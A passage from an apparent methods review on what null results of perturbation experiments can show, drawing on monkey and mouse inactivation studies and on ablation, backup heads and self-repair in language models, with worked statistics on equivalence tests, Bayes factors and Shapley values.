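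## What a null result can and cannot show

When a perturbation leaves behaviour unchanged, we can conclude that the representation driving the behaviour lies elsewhere only if changing that representation in the same way would have changed the behaviour. This assumption depends on several other conditions, and if any of them is false, the null result has another explanation.

| Premise | Check in a brain | Check in a network |
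|---|---|---|
| The perturbation changed the activity | Record or image the target during the perturbation | Read the altered values back during the run |
| It changed the variable of interest | Decode the variable from the perturbed activity | Train a new decoder on the altered states |
| The behavioural measure could have shown an effect | Include trials of medium difficulty | Compare the scores of the possible answers, not just the answer |
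| The sample was large enough | Compute the range of effects that the data allow | Do the same across prompts |
| Nothing else made up for the loss | Record from other areas at the same time | Compare later layers with and without the perturbation |
| The readout treats the perturbed state normally | Compare the state with natural ones from the same task | Do the same, or patch in a natural value |

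### Did the perturbation work?

In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision* (2016), Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues studied the caudal intraparietal area (CIP), a part of parietal cortex that helps monkeys see the shape of surfaces in depth. They injected muscimol into CIP in one hemisphere of three monkeys, then used functional MRI to scan the monkeys as they looked at curved and flat surfaces. The cortex around CIP normally responds more to curved surfaces. Muscimol reduced this extra response to 43% of what it was after saline injections. But in two of the ten muscimol sessions, it had no effect, even around the injection site.

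The researchers suggest that the injected volume may have been too small, the drug may have been less active, or other mechanisms may have compensated. Without the scans, a behavioural null on those two days would have looked like evidence against CIP. The team tested behaviour in separate sessions, so the scans can't show whether the drug worked in those sessions. If one injection in five also failed there, an average loss of 4 points in accuracy would mean a loss of 5 points on the days when the drug worked.

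A null result can also occur because the perturbation was too weak. Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, trained mice to push or pull a small joystick depending on how fast it vibrated. They silenced cortex optogenetically, by shining blue light through the skull to excite its inhibitory cells. At 3 milliwatts, silencing a single area had no significant effect (p = 0.223). At 9 milliwatts, silencing either of two forelimb motor areas during the vibration made the mice choose the wrong direction more often.

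Morandell and Huber suspect that too many neurons stayed active at the lower power. Shining 3 milliwatts on each of the two areas at the same time impaired the mice, so the weak light did affect the cortex. Neither a faulty laser nor an irrelevant area therefore explains the null result.

Even a large change in activity may leave most of the variable of interest in place. On average, 43% of the extra response to curved surfaces remained after the muscimol, although functional MRI measures blood flow and so reflects neural activity only indirectly. In a network too, the variable may remain in directions that the intervention didn't change, which is why the table includes the suggestion to train a new decoder rather than reuse the old one.

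### Could the measure have shown an effect?

Silencing CIP had a small effect on behaviour. Two of the monkeys judged whether a surface in a random-dot display was convex or concave. The experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the display's coherence, the share of it that carried a consistent depth signal. At 20% coherence, accuracy fell by a statistically significant 4% in monkey S and 2% in monkey R. At 30% and 50%, only monkey S got significantly worse. Van Dromme and colleagues report no significant drop for either monkey at 10%.

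Testing monkey R only on the clearer displays would have given a null result for an area that contributes to the task. A perturbation may not reduce accuracy measurably if the task is so easy that the system can lose a good deal of information and still answer correctly, or so hard that there is little accuracy left to lose.

Language models have the same problem, because the most probable word can stay the same while its lead over the alternative shrinks. In the four-unit example, an experimenter who measured the sum as well as the choice would have seen the effect of setting h1 to 0.

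We can also miss an effect when the perturbation changes which trials can be analyzed. When Morandell and Huber used light to silence both forelimb areas during the answer period, the mice moved the joystick on only 38.6% of trials. The researchers could judge the choice of direction only on those trials, which may be the ones where the light silenced the areas least effectively.

### How to give evidence for no effect

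The same experiment shows that a non-significant result can be weak evidence of no effect. Morandell and Huber measured choice with d′, an index that is 0 for guessing and rises as the mice tell the two vibrations apart better. In five mice, it averaged 2.1 without light and 1.4 when light silenced both areas during the answer period. The difference was not significant (p = 0.285), and they concluded that by this stage the motor cortex no longer affects which movement the mouse chooses.

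A fall of 0.7 is not small, though. Silencing the same areas during the delay before the answer period lowered d′ to 0.9, a fall of 1.2, and they treated that as a real effect. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that conventional statistics only lets an experimenter say that the data failed to reject the null hypothesis. To conclude more than that, we need to know which effects the data rule out.

The reported standard errors are 0.2 and 0.4. If we treat the two averages as independent, which is only roughly right because the same mice supplied both, the standard error of the difference is

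√(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45

With five mice, a 90% confidence interval extends about 2.13 standard errors in each direction. The interval for the fall in d′ therefore runs from −0.25, a slight improvement, to 1.65, a larger loss than the one during the delay.

An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. The experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, for example a change of 0.5 in d′. They test two hypotheses, that d′ falls by at least 0.5 and that it rises by at least 0.5, and claim equivalence only if they can reject both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Here the interval extends outside that range, so the data don't show that there is an effect, or that any effect is too small to matter.

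If other mice vary as much as these five did, the experimenter would need at least 13 mice for the interval to be narrow enough, and with 13 the measured difference would have to be almost exactly zero. About 36 mice would give an 80% chance of passing the test if the light has no effect. The experimenter should choose the limit, here 0.5, before collecting the data, because the result depends heavily on it. With a limit of 2, the original five mice would pass, although a fall of 2 would leave them close to guessing.

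A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Let D be the measured fall and s its standard error. Suppose that the null hypothesis predicts no effect, and that the alternative predicts effects spread around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If we treat s as known, which is generous with five mice, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is

BF = √((s² + τ²) / s²) × exp(−(D² / 2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²)))

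The fall of 1.2 during the delay is a reasonable guide to how large an effect might be, so we set τ = 1.2. With D = 0.7 and s² = 0.2, the result is 0.98. The two hypotheses predicted the data almost equally well, so someone who was undecided before the experiment should still be undecided.

Even if d′ had not fallen in these five mice, the Bayes factor would have been only 2.9, just below 3, a common threshold for moderate evidence. With 36 mice and no measured fall, it would be about 7.3.

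The choice of τ can decide the outcome, as the limit can in an equivalence test. With τ = 5, the original data give a Bayes factor of 3.3 in favour of no effect, but only because most of the changes the alternative predicts are impossible. A mouse that starts at 2.1 reaches pure guessing after a fall of 2.1.

None of these calculations shows that the perturbation worked, so the experimenter also needs a positive control, a case in which the same tool produces an effect on the same measure. Silencing the forelimb areas during the delay is a good positive control for silencing them during the answer period, because only the timing differs.

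Morandell and Huber also silenced the posterior parietal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which other experiments had linked to choice, and found no effect on d′. The effects in motor cortex are a weaker control for these areas, because they show that the laser could change behaviour in this task but not that the light silenced these two areas as well as it silenced motor cortex.

These two null results also come from only three mice. The p-values for d′ were all above 0.95, but a p-value doesn't measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect. An exact rank test comparing three values with three others can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every mouse does worse with the light on. The study's test combined several conditions, so its limit is somewhat different, but with only three mice it had little power.

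A similar problem affects comparisons between perturbations. During the delay, silencing either forelimb area alone had no significant effect on d′ (p = 0.130 and 0.181), but silencing both did (p = 0.025). When Morandell and Huber directly compared silencing both areas with silencing each one alone, neither difference was significant (p = 0.197 and 0.128). Silencing both may well have a larger effect, but these data don't establish it, which weakens any argument that each area compensates for the loss of the other.

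### Why off-manifold nulls are weaker

Even a large experiment with a working perturbation and a sensitive measure does not establish whether the readout received a state it processes normally. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore interpret null results differently on and off the manifold.

If the perturbation was on-manifold, they consider the null result meaningful and offer two explanations. First, the correlation between the activity and the behaviour may be epiphenomenal, meaning that the activity accompanies the behaviour without helping to cause it, as with the idle unit h3 in the four-unit example. Second, the experimenter may need to perturb other neurons, or more of them, to control the behaviour. If the readout in that example took a majority vote of h1, h2 and h3, flipping any one of them would change nothing, but flipping two would reverse the choice. In both cases, the experimenter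 should search a larger set of neurons, whereas after a selective outcome the search narrows.

Jazayeri and Afraz list three possible explanations for an off-manifold null: the area may be irrelevant to the behaviour, the perturbed set of neurons may have too few dimensions to control it, or the perturbation may fail to target the neural code even though the chosen neurons contain it. The first two are very similar to the explanations for an on-manifold null. The third applies only off the manifold, and because of it they count off-manifold nulls among the least informative results. Anyone testing a hypothesis such as "this variable does not influence behaviour" tacitly assumes that the experiment won't put the variable into a state the system never visits.

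A hypothetical example illustrates how much the third possibility can matter. Suppose the experimenter initially thinks the chosen neurons are as likely to contain the code as not. If they do, a well-targeted perturbation produces a detectable effect 90% of the time. If they don't, a false positive occurs 5% of the time. A null result is then 9.5 times as probable without the code as with it (0.95 against 0.10), so the experimenter should become about 90% confident that the code isn't there.

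Now suppose that an off-manifold perturbation misses the code half the time, and a miss looks the same as perturbing irrelevant neurons. The probability of a null result when the neurons do contain the code rises to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. The same null result should then raise confidence that the neurons lack the code only from 50% to about 64%. More trials don't fix this, because each repeats the same badly targeted perturbation.

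Another kind of perturbation may reveal an effect that the first one missed. Van Dromme and colleagues also stimulated CIP with an electric current in two monkeys. The current activated several nearby parietal areas but not the anterior inferotemporal cortex, an area at the far end of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Muscimol in CIP, however, had reduced that area's extra response to curved surfaces to 52% of its normal level, so the null result from stimulation does not show that CIP has no influence there.

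They infer that CIP influences the inferotemporal cortex indirectly, through other parietal areas, but caution that the absence of activation doesn't rule out a direct connection. Perhaps the areas in between pass on the activity that a curved surface produces but not the activity from an electrical current. That would fit the third possibility, though the experiment didn't test it.

Even an on-manifold perturbation usually makes the activity of the chosen units inconsistent with that of other units. If the readout also uses those other units, the inconsistency might prevent the perturbed units from affecting it. An on-manifold null result is much better evidence than an off-manifold one when the readout depends mainly on the chosen units, but the experimenter often doesn't know whether it does.

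### Double dissociations

In a double dissociation, activating cells of type X changes behaviour A but not behaviour B, while activating cells of type Y changes B but not A. Researchers usually take this as strong evidence that X serves A and Y serves B. The design addresses several common worries about null results. X's effect on A shows that activating X worked, and Y's effect on B shows that the measure of B could detect a change.

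Jazayeri and Afraz object that both null results may come from off-manifold perturbations. X may also contribute to B in a way the stimulation doesn't reproduce.

It is easy to build a system in which this happens. Let there be two X cells, x1 and x2, and two Y cells, y1 and y2, with

A = (x1 + x2) + (y1 − y2)

B = (x1 − x2) + (y1 + y2)

Light that raises both X cells by the same amount changes A but not B, because the difference between x1 and x2 stays the same. Light on both Y cells changes B but not A. The experimenter sees a perfect double dissociation, although both cell types drive both behaviours equally. If x1 normally rises when x2 falls during B, raising them together is also off-manifold for B. Silencing the X cells would reveal their role in B if x1 and x2 normally differ during B.

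Morandell and Huber describe a double dissociation in time. Silencing motor cortex before the signal to move impaired the choice of direction but not the probability of responding, and silencing it after the signal did the reverse. The claim that choice survives silencing after the signal relies partly on a fall in d′ from 2.1 to 1.4, which is much weaker evidence than no change would be. In nine mice, they also found that silencing either area alone during the answer period left the proportion of correct choices unchanged. Their conclusion may be right, but the claimed null effect on choice of silencing both areas together does little to support it.

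### The ventral intraparietal area

An unusually well-studied null result comes from the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) of the macaque. A monkey sits on a moving platform in front of a screen and reports whether it is heading left or right of straight ahead. It can use the motion of the platform, sensed through the vestibular organs of the inner ear, the motion of the image on the screen, or both. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* (Zhou and Gu, 2022) reviews experiments in which VIP neurons carried strong signals about both kinds of motion, and their activity correlated strongly with the monkey's choices from trial to trial. Yet injecting muscimol into VIP had no significant effect on performance with either cue.

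Good positive controls show that the method can detect quite small effects. In the same set of experiments, muscimol in the parieto-insular vestibular cortex made the monkeys much worse at judging heading from the platform's motion. Muscimol in area MSTd, which responds to visual motion, caused a several-fold rise in the smallest heading difference that they could reliably detect on the screen. In an earlier experiment on MSTd, the corresponding threshold for platform motion rose by only 10% on average, but the rise was statistically significant. A weak dose is also not an obvious explanation, since *Dynamics of Heading and Choice-Related Signals in the Parieto-Insular Vestibular Cortex* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the VIP injections as large and on both sides of the brain.

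Zhou and Gu conclude that the signals in VIP may not be critical in this task. In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) modelled the monkey's judgement as a weighted combination of estimates from different areas and fitted the model to recordings and inactivation results from VIP and MSTd. They found that, depending on how noise is shared between neurons, the data are consistent with the brain giving VIP too little weight or too much, and the latter is nearly the opposite of Zhou and Gu's conclusion.

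A simplified version of their model shows how too much weight can produce a null result. Let x be the heading estimate from VIP and y the estimate from MSTd. Suppose their errors are independent, with variances of 3 and 1, and the brain combines them as

e = ax + (1 − a)y

The monkey chooses left or right by the sign of e. The variance of e is 3a² + (1 − a)², which has a minimum of 0.75 at a = 1/4. Silencing VIP sets x to 0, so the choice depends only on the sign of y, whose variance is 1. If a = 1/4, silencing VIP would therefore raise the threshold by about 15%.

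But the variance of e is also exactly 1 when a = 0 and when a = 1/2, so silencing VIP has no effect on the threshold in either case. The brain ignores VIP at a = 0, but at a = 1/2 it relies on VIP as much as on MSTd, and removing VIP takes away as much noise as useful information. Because the variance is a parabola in a, the null result still occurs at a weight of zero and at twice the best weight when the errors have other variances or are correlated.

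The larger weight also reproduces the puzzle in the recordings. At a = 1/2, the correlation with e is 0.87 for x and only 0.5 for y, so VIP predicts the choice better than MSTd does. Silencing MSTd leaves only x, and the threshold rises by about 73%. At a = 0, VIP can predict the choice only because it shares noise with the neurons the brain does use.

A perturbation that adds a bias should separate these two cases. Raising x shifts e by half as much if a = 1/2, but doesn't change e if a = 0. Zhang and Britten (2011), in *Parietal Area VIP Causally Influences Heading Perception during Pursuit Eye Movements*, found that microstimulation in VIP biased monkeys' choices towards the heading that cells at the stimulated site preferred. This is evidence against a weight of zero, but it is not decisive. The current may have reached other areas through passing fibres. The monkeys also made some of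 their judgements while their eyes followed a moving target, whereas monkeys in the platform task normally kept their eyes still. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes whether VIP contributes to heading perception as not yet fully resolved.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose testing this more directly by measuring how well neurons predict the choice while part of the system is inactive. In the two-estimate model, if VIP had a weight of 1/2, silencing it doubles the correlation between y and the signal behind the choice, from 0.5 to 1. If VIP had no weight, the correlation stays at 1. Recording from MSTd during the muscimol sessions could help distinguish an area the brain ignores from one it relies on too much, even though the monkeys' performance is the same in both cases.

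## Null results caused by redundancy and compensation

A system can use a unit and still perform just as well without it. In the four-unit example, setting h1 to 0 changes no choices because h2 is enough, and setting h2 to 0 changes none because h1 is enough. Setting both to 0 reduces the choice to guessing. An experimenter who zeroes the units one at a time therefore gets a null result for each of h1, h2 and h3, although h3 is the only one of the three that the readout does not use.

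In standing redundancy, both copies are active all the time and either is enough, whereas a backup unit contributes nothing while the first unit works. Suppose the output is h + b, where h is normally 1 and b = max(0, 1 − h). In the intact system b is 0, so it looks idle in recordings, and removing it changes nothing. Removing h raises b to 1, and the output stays at 1. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a backup from a standing copy, because in both cases removing either unit gives a null result and removing both gives a loss. The experimenter has to record the second unit before and after the first is removed.

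Slow recovery differs from both because the perturbation impairs behaviour at first. The system then adapts over hundreds of trials, or over days or weeks, so an experimenter who tests late or averages over a long session may find no effect.

### Two hemispheres with the same plan

While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in a premotor area called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire in a pattern that depends on which movement is coming. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence large parts of ALM. The difference in activity between the planned movements soon came back when they silenced it in one hemisphere, but not when they silenced it in both.

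If the plan recovers after one-sided silencing but not after two-sided silencing, the most obvious explanation is that each hemisphere holds a copy and the intact copy restores the other through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres connecting the two sides. Another possibility is that the two-sided silencing affected more tissue, since a large enough loss might be unrecoverable wherever it occurs. The comparison is cleanest when both conditions silence the same total amount of tissue.

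There is also evidence that doesn't depend on volume. According to a Chen Institute report of a talk by Shaul Druckmann, who worked on the silencing study, his group fitted a model in which each side of ALM switches between two states. Each side received a lot of information from the other when it encoded the mouse's choice weakly, and very little when it encoded the choice strongly. If that is right, the exchange between hemispheres increases when one of them has lost the plan.

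The speed of recovery can also show whether an area is one redundant copy among several. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* argues that if several areas hold a choice independently, activity should recover quickly after a brief perturbation of any one of them, but if one area drives the choice in the others, briefly perturbing that area should have a lasting effect. It reports that perturbing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in orienting movements, had a lasting effect on ALM, which suggests that the colliculus isn't just another redundant copy.

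One-sided perturbations can hide behavioural deficits in the same way. Researchers usually describe performance in perceptual decision tasks with a psychometric curve, which plots how often the animal chooses one side against the strength of the evidence for it. A flatter curve means lower sensitivity, and a shifted curve means a bias. In *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task*, perturbing the projection from secondary motor cortex to the colliculus on one side biased choices but left the curve's slope unchanged, while perturbing it on both sides flattened the curve. The other hemisphere may have compensated in the one-sided experiments, but according to the study, the strong bias may also have made a small change in slope hard to measure.

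### The dispute over the lateral intraparietal area

The best-known argument about compensation concerns the macaque lateral intraparietal area (LIP). When a monkey judges which way a display is moving and reports its answer with an eye movement, the firing rates of LIP neurons gradually rise or fall, and they change faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons that add up evidence until there is enough for a decision should fire this way, so for years LIP was a leading candidate for where such decisions form.

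Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in two monkeys in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), which represents visual motion, and then silenced each with muscimol. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54. But muscimol in MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions, while muscimol in LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not significant (p = 0.16). Silencing LIP did not significantly change bias either.

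This null result meets most of the conditions for such an inference. In every session, recordings from electrodes a millimetre from the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing. The drug also changed behaviour in a control task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.88% less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. The MT result shows that the motion task could reveal a loss.

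The published t statistics indicate roughly which effects the data rule out. For sensitivity, a drop of 3.7% with t = −1.4 implies a standard error of about 2.6%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% gain to a 9% loss. That excludes an effect close to that of silencing MT. For bias, a shift of −0.4% with t = −0.08 implies a standard error of about 5%, so the interval extends about 10% in each direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate bias, and a later experiment found an effect on bias.

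Katz and colleagues looked for compensation in several ways. They found no trend in performance within or across sessions. In six more sessions, they placed both targets on the side represented by the silenced hemisphere, where the other hemisphere could help less, and again saw no clear change. They conclude that LIP's decision-related signals do not appear critical for computing these decisions, but acknowledge that parallel processing elsewhere might make LIP unnecessary in this task.

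Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, object that Katz and colleagues' experiment tested the motor side of the decision, choosing where to move, rather than the evaluation of the stimulus. Katz and colleagues had placed an eye-movement target in the silenced part of the visual field and the moving pattern outside it, and had noted that nobody had yet tested the reverse arrangement with inactivation. Zhou and Freedman reach the conclusion in their title, and the University of Chicago's *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images* describes the area as crucial to decisions about images in view. Their objection doesn't involve compensation, and it implies that the null result may be sound for LIP's role in choosing where to move but uninformative about its role in evaluating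 the stimulus.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues argue mainly for compensation. They first mapped the part of LIP whose neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found that it stretched 6 to 10 millimetres along the brain. They then silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as in the earlier experiments. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. Three of the monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received a gene for a receptor that silences neurons in response to injections of the drug clozapine.

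In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In the sessions with a significant initial bias, the monkeys were right on only about 60% of early trials where that side was correct, compared with 80% to 100% where the other side was. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, even though the neurons stayed silent throughout. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of a session, the monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side, so the recovery was specific to the trained task.

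Part of the decline within sessions may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers pooled sessions that began with a significant bias. Sessions chosen for an extreme start tend to look less extreme later. This effect probably doesn't explain a decline to almost nothing, and it can't explain the weakening across sessions.

If the bias does fade, averaging over a session makes it hard to detect. For example, a bias that falls steadily to zero by trial 500 averages only a quarter of its starting value over 1,000 trials. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments also silenced only some of the relevant neurons, leaving spared tissue nearby to compensate more quickly. They add that the monkeys may not have needed to accumulate evidence over time in the task used by Katz and colleagues, because the moving elements in the display were conspicuous, in which case there was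 little reason to expect LIP to matter.

These explanations are plausible, but one could say "compensation was too fast to see" about almost any null result. That claim needs independent support, such as recordings from the area that supposedly takes over. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which area that is. It could be the spared part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, or another area such as the frontal eye field.

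A simpler possibility is that no area took over LIP's function. A monkey that keeps missing rewards on one side can learn to favour that side, which cancels the bias without replacing whatever LIP contributed. This strategy could not cancel effects on sensitivity, but those were inconsistent between animals from the start.

The two sets of results agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, silencing LIP on one side made monkeys less likely to choose the opposite side, whether in the free-choice task or in early perceptual decisions. Neither showed a reliable loss of sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in the prior probability or value of one answer, so even their positive result isn't strong evidence that LIP accumulates evidence. But it is good evidence that LIP can influence these decisions without being necessary for them over a whole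 session.

Recovery can take much longer after permanent damage. In the preliminary study *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, macaques with a lesion in one frontal lobe did worse on a short-term memory task and improved after about eight weeks. After a second lesion, on the other side, they recovered only weakly. The intact side may have supported the first recovery, but as with the silencing of ALM, the result is ambiguous because the second lesion also increased the total damage.

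### Backup heads and self-repair in language models

When an earlier component of a language model is missing, later layers can behave differently within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. A model with fixed weights cannot recover gradually across runs, because nothing carries over between them.

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in 2022, while tracing the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The circuit's final steps involve a few attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some of these, called name mover heads, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated them, other heads in later layers began copying the name. They called these "backup name mover heads".

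The name movers and the backup heads may not be very different. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text. The backup heads start copying names in this task too when they are given the name movers' input directly. Perhaps both groups respond to the same signal, and the backup heads are normally inactive because the name movers have already acted on it. The test is drastic, though, because skipping the layers in between is equivalent to zeroing every component in them.

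McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar for whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit (score) of the model's chosen next token. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with the output it produces on another prompt.

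For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect on the logit, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information and so should have at least as large an effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Several later MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each position separately) had been lowering the chosen token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation was partial, so ablation still lowered the logit on average. Compensation also appeared without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so directly rewards redundancy.

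Rushing and Nanda define the amount of repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. If no later component changed its contribution, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

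They measured this on about a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B, an open model, and on similar or smaller samples in several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect did not predict the result of ablation at all.

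An experimenter who ranks heads by ablation will therefore underrate some of them. Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem for finding a circuit than it sounds, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

### Repair as a side effect of ablation

Some of the repair appeared for heads in the final layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer comes afterwards. The cause is LayerNorm, a step that divides the stream by a factor S, proportional to the stream's length, before the model computes its logits. Heads often push the stream in the same direction as other components, so removing one tends to shorten the stream and reduce the factor to some smaller value S′. Everything that remains is then scaled up. Rushing and Nanda derive

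Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

This can reproduce the example above even if no component responds to the loss. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 and the measured repair is 0.29.

This kind of repair, however, does little to restore the model's preference for the correct token, because the scaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head doesn't affect it directly. The correct token's lead is 1 before the ablation. Without rescaling, removing the head would cut the lead to 0.5. With rescaling, the two logits become 14.79 and 14.28, and the lead is 0.51. By the formula, rescaling has repaired more than half of the head's effect, but it has restored only 0.01 of the 0.5 lost from the lead.

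The kind of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank the LayerNorm scaling factor on 90.66% of these tokens, replacing it with its average did so on 98.75%, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them. In another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but call this a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

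They take this as a warning that an ablation may produce a combination of activations that no text could produce and that the model was never trained to handle. Some apparent repair may be only an artifact of such activations. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm factor at its original value.

### A standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda also describe self-repair that comes from an opposing component. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, even though no spare component has taken over.

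Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is of this kind. They studied four open models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Each statement had a partner that differed only in its truth. If the core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

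a(λ) = ((1 + λ) / 2) a + ((1 − λ) / 2) a′

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = −1 it takes the partner's, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

An ordinary ablation applies a dose that the experimenter did not choose. With a = 3 and a′ = 1, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the signal past the value that indicates the opposite verdict, although the experimenter meant to delete it. With a = 3 and a′ = −3, zero is the neutral midpoint.

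They then measured how much each of many other units contributed to the verdict at each dose. A straight line described the contribution of most of them:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the range over which each unit varied.

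The intermediate doses are necessary because a full ablation can't distinguish a backup unit that responds linearly from one that switches on at a threshold. The backup unit from the start of this section follows b = max(0, 1 − h), which equals 1 − h as long as h is at most 1. It always responds to h rather than detecting a failure, and it outputs 0 in the intact system only because h happens to be 1. A true switch might stay at 0 until h fell below 0.5 and then jump to 1. Both units are 0 when h is 1 and 1 when h is 0, but lowering h to 0.7 raises the first to 0.3 and leaves the switch at 0.

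Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers conclude that the reported backup was the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. But the other three heads didn't follow a line, and the rest of the results come from a single task with a one-word answer, for which the researchers chose candidate units whose weights were linked to words about truth and falsity. It is too early to say that most self-repair works this way.

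The evidence is mixed on whether repair is only a reaction to off-manifold input. The straight lines hold for doses between −1 and 1, where the core neuron stays between two values it takes naturally, so the coupling is not just an artefact of extreme activations. But a value between two natural ones need not be natural, as with h1 in the four-unit example. And at λ = −1 the core neuron no longer matches the rest of the network, so the intervention is at best on-manifold for that neuron alone.

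Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they refer to different quantities and swapping in a partner's value may not shorten the stream the way deleting a head does. To estimate how much of the repair is a side effect, an experimenter can compare a deletion with a swap in the same components.

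### Perturbing combinations

If either of two units is enough to produce an output, the experimenter has to perturb both together to see an effect. The table compares three ways two units might produce an output of 1: in the OR system, either unit suffices; in the AND system, both must work; and in the last, only unit 1 matters.

| | OR | AND | Unit 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
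| Output with unit 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with unit 2 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of unit 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of unit 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Single removals in the OR system suggest that neither unit matters. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Start with every unit off, switch them on one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output when it comes on. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. In the OR system, whichever unit comes on first gets all the credit, and each comes first half the time. For n units the formula is

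φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S of units that excludes unit i, |S| is the number of units in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those units work.

In the four-unit example, let v be accuracy and let "off" mean set to 0. Accuracy is 100% if h1 or h2 is on and 50% otherwise. h1 and h2 therefore get 25 percentage points each and h3 gets none, so the method correctly distinguishes the two redundant units from an idle one.

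The Shapley value doesn't reveal how units combine, since OR and AND give the same values. For that, the experimenter can compute the interaction

v(both) − v(unit 1) − v(unit 2) + v(neither)

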